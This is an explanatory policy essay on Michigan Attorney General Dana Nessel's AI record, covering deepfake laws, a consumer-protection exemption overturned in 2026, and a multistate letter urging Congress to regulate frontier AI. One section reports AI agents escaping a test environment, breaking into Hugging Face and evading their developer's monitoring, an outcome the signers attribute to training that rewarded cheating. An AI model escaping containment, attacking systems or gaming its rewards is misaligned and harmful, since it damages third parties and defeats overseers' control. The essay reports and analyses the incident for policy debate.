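Michigan also has laws written specifically for AI. In 2023 it began to require disclosures on political ads made with AI and restricted deceptive AI-made media about candidates in the 90 days before an election. Two bills on sexual deepfakes became law in August 2025. House Bill 4047 made it a crime to create or distribute such images of a real person without consent and allowed victims to sue, and House Bill 4048 added the offenses to the state's sentencing guidelines.

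A consumer protection statute would rarely help with deepfakes. A man who makes a fake nude image of a former girlfriend isn't selling her anything, and a false video of a candidate is not usually a consumer transaction. Harassment and defamation laws cover some of this conduct, but a victim may struggle to apply either to a fake image. Deepfakes therefore show what Michigan gains from AI-specific law better than chatbot marketing does, and they are a difficult case for Castro's view that existing law covers most of the harm.

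The deepfake laws are a less convincing example of what the moratorium would have blocked, because the House's exemption for provisions with criminal penalties would probably have protected the criminal part of the sexual deepfake law, though the victim's right to sue was less secure.

### The exemption in Michigan's own statute

While Nessel was urging Congress to preserve state powers, Michigan's courts were keeping her from using much of her own consumer statute.

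The Michigan Consumer Protection Act prohibits at least 39 kinds of unfair, unconscionable or deceptive conduct in transactions for personal, family or household purposes, according to Butzel's *Michigan Supreme Court Expands Liability Under the Michigan Consumer Protection Act* (2026). But section 4(1)(a) exempts a "transaction or conduct specifically authorized" under laws that a state or federal regulator administers. Varnum's *Michigan Supreme Court Opens Door to Increased MCPA Enforcement* (2026) describes this exemption as the center of the dispute.

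The state's Supreme Court read the Act's exemption broadly in *Smith v. Globe Life* (1999) and *Liss v. Lewiston-Richards* (2007). Michigan Public's *Split Michigan Supreme Court overturns rules against insulin maker, setting new precedent* (2026) explained that the Act did not apply if the law authorized a company's general line of business, even when the company had allegedly done something the law did not allow. A licensed insurer, for example, could escape the Act after lying about what a policy covered. The Michigan Department of Attorney General (2025) complained that the exemption had come to include car sales, home repairs, telecommunications and prescription drugs.

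A licensed lender or phone company that misled customers through a chatbot would probably have succeeded with this defense, though an AI company without a license would have had trouble using it. For licensed businesses, the claim that existing law already dealt with AI's harms was much weaker in Michigan than in states with fuller statutes, which helps Nessel's case for AI laws. But Michigan's courts had created the gap, and it would have remained even if Congress had left every state law alone.

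Nessel set out to overturn *Smith* and *Liss* in 2022, when she began investigating how the drug company Eli Lilly priced insulin. A court authorized her subpoenas, and she asked for a ruling that the exemption did not block the investigation. The lower courts followed the two decisions and ruled for Lilly.

On July 31, 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court overruled both decisions 4–3. A company now has to show that the law authorizes the specific transaction or conduct at issue, not just its general business. The majority found that the earlier courts had effectively deleted the words "specifically authorized" from the statute, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The dissenters argued that Nessel lacked standing because she had not yet accused Lilly of violating the Act.

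The court sent the case back to the circuit court to determine whether the law specifically authorizes the conduct Nessel wants to investigate, without deciding whether Lilly had done anything wrong. The Michigan Department of Attorney General had promised to keep working with the Legislature to strengthen the Act, but the court removed the main obstacle before legislators did.

Nessel called *Smith* and *Liss* "abhorrent decisions" in the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel on MSC Reversing Controversial Consumer Protection Decisions* (2026). Her office said they had protected businesses even when the licensing agency had no power to help consumers. The Michigan Chamber (2026) predicted "duplicative oversight" and frivolous lawsuits against more than 80 regulated industries and professions. Some duplication is likely, since an insurer may now have to answer to both its regulator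 and the attorney general. The Chamber made a similar complaint about separate state AI rules, but here both sets of rules come from the same state. The attorney general's oversight isn't duplicative, however, when the regulator can't compensate or protect a deceived customer.

The exemption could still matter for AI because it covers conduct authorized under federal as well as state law. If Congress created an AI regulator that approved particular products or features, a company could argue that the approval exempted them from the Michigan Act, even if the federal law did not preempt state law. Under the July ruling, that argument would depend on exactly what the regulator had approved. Nessel leaves office five months after the ruling, so Savit will probably be the one to find out how far the restored Act reaches.

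### Fraud, children and discrimination

Children are the main subject of Nessel's AI enforcement work. They are the focus of the 2023 letter and prominent in the December 2025 letter and the Character.AI filings. Fraud is more prominent in her own statements, especially her May 2025 warning about scammers, and deception is the legal basis for much of her office's work. In October 2026 she also challenged the state utility commission's approval of the utility DTE's power contracts with Google for a data center (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *AG Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts*, 2026), but that dispute concerns utility regulation rather than AI products' effects on users.

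Discrimination gets much less attention in these letters and filings. The closest they come to addressing it is the May 2025 coalition letter's defense of privacy laws that make companies assess the risks of profiling people. The Consumer Protection Act would also be of little help in some of the most important discrimination cases. Rejecting a job applicant is not a consumer purchase, so a biased hiring system would fall under civil rights law.

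Nessel's record is strongest on child safety, where the White House has said it is most willing to leave states alone. Trump exempted child safety when he asked his advisers to draft a proposal to override state AI laws, while his order and the Justice Department's first intervention both opposed Colorado's rules on discrimination. Someone could agree with everything Nessel's office has done for children and still want Congress to override state laws like Colorado's.

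## The September 2026 letter asking Congress to regulate advanced AI

On September 24, 2026, Nessel joined 25 other attorneys general in a letter asking Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. Since May 2025, she had mostly asked Congress to leave state laws alone, and the harms she named were ones that a consumer protection office routinely handles. The new letter was about the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, and whether their makers can control them.

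Letitia James of New York led the group, which came from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, according to Connecticut Daily Intel's *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). The group wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and tools. On July 16, 2026, it reported that an unknown party was attacking its systems. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. In *Attorney General Rayfield Urges Congress to Set Safety Rules*, Nguyen (2026) wrote for Oregon's attorney general that a person who did the same would have committed a crime. Anthropic, Meta and at least one Chinese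 lab later reported similar incidents of their own.

The signers complained that OpenAI knew what its agents could do and failed to monitor them adequately. A letter that 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent to OpenAI in early August supports this complaint. Citing an interim report by Hugging Face, they wrote that OpenAI did not yet know its agents were behind the attack when Hugging Face noticed it and went to the FBI. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish its findings.

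The September signers blamed reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for reaching a goal and penalize it for failing. If developers check only whether the model finished the task, they reward cheating as much as honest work, and the model may learn to cheat. Nessel's office called the agents' behavior "a direct result of their training" in a release that The Alpena News published as *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). This explanation is plausible, but the fault lies more in what developers reward than in the method, since they can also use reinforcement learning to penalize a model for breaking rules if they notice the violation.

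### What the attorneys general asked for

The signers wanted federal experts to oversee safety testing and apply consistent benchmarks, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Companies still mostly decide what to test and which results are good enough. A federal body could hold them all to one standard, which a state attorney general's office would struggle to do without its own specialists. Fixed benchmarks would quickly go out of date, so the experts would need the power to change them.

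The attorneys general also asked for government-led investigations of AI incidents, with public findings. OpenAI's conduct is the best argument for this. They said the company first described a few agents pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". Connecticut Daily Intel reported that outside researchers then found that over 1,200 of its agents had worked together on more complicated projects, beginning no later than May. A company that investigates itself has reasons to describe an incident narrowly, even if it never lies. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack, while the attorneys general asked for a uniform procedure that would also cover later incidents.

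Their demand for safety leaders "unburdened by profit maximization" is vaguer. Congress could meet it by letting a company's safety staff stop a release, or by having the government make that decision instead. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, which oversaw the company's review of the attack, but the signers evidently did not think that was enough. They argued that AI companies may be able to prevent these harms but have too little incentive to act quickly.

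The signers then asked for international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent "harmful superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything. No state could arrange such cooperation, because the Constitution forbids states from making treaties. The signers also wanted safeguards against anticompetitive behavior, which would matter if rival companies agreed to slow down together.

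Finally, the letter called on Congress not to preempt state AI laws and to give state attorneys general "full authority" to enforce federal ones (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

### Catastrophic risk in the letter and in Nessel's own words

The signers wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". They also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. The attorneys general thus raised human extinction with Congress but did not adopt his estimate, which is one researcher's judgment.

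Nessel's statement is more restrained. She called for guardrails "before these powerful systems cause irreparable harm to our global infrastructure" and urged Congress not to "wait for the next crisis", but she mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. Her concern is closer to that of the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI, who had warned three weeks earlier that rogue models could endanger digital infrastructure and other essential systems (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). She presumably takes the possibility of harmful superintelligence seriously, since she signed a letter asking for help in preventing it, but what she has said doesn't show how likely she thinks it is.

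This claim goes well beyond her May 2025 warning about scammers, and her office's consumer cases do little to support it. A chatbot flattering a lonely teenager is very weak evidence that an AI agent could damage a power grid. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because the agents got past their developer's controls and harmed another company. But breaking into one website is much easier than causing irreparable harm to the world's infrastructure.

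### Whether Nessel changed her position

Asking for federal rules is consistent with Nessel's position in 2025, when she objected to losing state laws, not to federal regulation. She had told Congress to work with the states, and she signed letters that May and November inviting federal regulation. The May signers conceded that AI's national security questions are properly federal.

In a new admission about the limits of those laws, the September signers said they were already working to hold AI companies accountable under state law, but that federal oversight was "urgently needed to prevent future disasters", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). A consumer protection suit usually comes after the harm. That may be acceptable when a company has misled its customers, since a court can order refunds, but such a suit is a poor way to prevent a disaster.

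Nessel's 2025 statements left open whether a good federal law would satisfy her. The letter also partly answers that question, since it asks for a comprehensive federal law but still rejects preemption.

Nessel spoke of "allowing states to retain the ability to protect their residents", which leaves more room for federal preemption than the letter does. A law that reserved the testing of frontier models to the federal government, but left states their consumer statutes, deepfake laws and chatbot rules, would not meet the letter's demand but might fit her description.

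### State enforcement and a federal floor

Concurrent enforcement lets both state officials and federal agencies enforce a federal law. Twenty-three attorneys general asked for this power over AI in June 2023, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was studying AI policy. They wanted to make the most of federal and state enforcement resources, and they also asked for outside audits of high-risk systems. The signers included Republicans from Arkansas, Ohio, South Carolina and Tennessee, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls for Federal Artificial Intelligence Policy That Requires Transparency* (2023) does not list Michigan among the states that signed. Nessel took up the idea later, through the May 2025 letter. That letter refers to an earlier comment, probably this one.

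A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves states free to demand more. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to the state. If Congress allowed them a week, they would still have to meet New York's deadline under a federal floor, but not under a federal ceiling. Under a ceiling with concurrent enforcement, New York's attorney general could sue a company that missed the federal deadline, but not one that reported on the fifth day.

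State enforcement is useful when Congress passes a good law and federal agencies neglect it. That could easily happen, since the Trump administration had rejected calls for federal AI regulation and, in June 2026, offered only voluntary reviews of new frontier models. If the federal law itself is weak, treating it as a floor lets states pass stricter laws.

Michigan would probably gain more from the power to enforce a federal safety law than from a federal floor. The frontier safety laws that the signers cited belong to California, New York and Illinois, so a floor would mainly preserve other states' rules in this area, while enforcing a federal law would be a new power for Michigan's attorney general.

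### The case for one rule on frontier models

A single national rule makes the most sense for safety testing. A company typically trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so there is no separate Michigan version for Michigan to regulate. If several states each required their own tests before release, everyone would have to wait for the slowest state before using the model. Companies would also have to spend scarce expert time repeating similar tests. Some of the most important tests, such as those for whether a model could help someone build a weapon, may depend on classified information that states do not have. The objection that state laws create a patchwork is often exaggerated for notices or deepfakes, but it is serious for safety testing.

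The letter also exposes a weakness in Nessel's reasoning. She wants states to keep the power to protect their residents, but a threat to global infrastructure is no more dangerous to Michigan's residents than to anyone else. Her argument is strong for state action against a local scam but much weaker for state rules on the design of a model that the whole country uses.

Some advocates of a single standard would still preempt state law before Congress has written that standard. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it works on a "durable national framework". This proposal has the same defect as the 2025 moratorium, because states would give up their laws in return for only a promise of a federal standard.

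Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft bill of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is a better offer because it would pair preemption with federal rules. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. As Roll Call reported, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have to explain how they handle the risk that a model evades oversight while the company is using it internally, a risk similar to what went wrong at OpenAI.

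Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could enforce these standards, so the draft would let them enforce the standards alongside the federal government but wouldn't make the standards a minimum that states could exceed. The office also said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the text doesn't distinguish this from preempting them. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum into a maximum.

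Most of the laws Nessel's office relies on would probably survive the draft's preemption. Michigan's deepfake laws concern what people do with AI, and its consumer protection statute does not specifically regulate how companies develop models. Chatbot laws are harder to classify. A state that bars chatbots from encouraging self-harm is regulating a product in use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply. The company could then argue that the state was regulating development. Critics of the draft expected its preemption to reach further in practice than the sponsors suggested.

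Anthropic's own proposal was weaker. On October 16, Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators of AI models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

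Three weeks earlier, the attorneys general had quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support of government involvement. Nessel's release also quoted OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wanted "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". A company can sincerely want national rules and also hope they will free it from state ones, so its support for regulation is not evidence that it accepts the letter's position on preemption.

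### Phil Weiser's alternative

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already described a compromise in late 2025, in a separate letter to congressional leaders, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*. Like the colleagues who signed the November letter, he opposed a broad moratorium. But he thought Congress could appropriately preempt state rules in most areas if its own framework were "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. He feared a "patchwork quilt of obligations" and cited his own state's AI Act as a law that imposed unnecessary costs.

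This arrangement is more convincing for testing frontier models. One strict standard would protect people in every state, including states whose legislatures have done nothing, and state officials could enforce it if federal agencies did not.

Congress would decide whether its own law was robust, so it could pass a weak one and still override stronger state laws. A federal floor would leave those state laws in place, which is the best reason to prefer the position in the letter Nessel signed. But a floor also makes a federal law harder to pass, because relief from state rules is probably what AI companies most want from Congress. The signers asked for strict regulation without offering the companies anything in return.

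Colorado nevertheless signed the September letter. Weiser may have changed his mind about preemption, or he may have accepted one demand he disagreed with for the sake of the others. Nessel could have made a similar compromise, and her looser wording on state powers is a reason not to treat every demand in the letter as her own.

### Republican support and the federal bills

Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican to sign. Republicans from at least five states had signed the May 2025 letter, which asked Congress only to leave state laws alone. Other Republican attorneys general were also concerned about the Hugging Face attack, but they put pressure on OpenAI instead of asking Congress for a new system of regulation. In their August letter, Bird and her 14 colleagues demanded that the company preserve its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, and Iowa was among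 the states that sued it in October. Only Drummond signed both the August and September letters. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress when the September letter arrived, so having only one Republican signature was a poor sign for its demands.

Congress had made some progress by then. In July, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

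Congress does not appear to have passed any of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. Bills still pending when the congressional term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Nessel will have left office by then.
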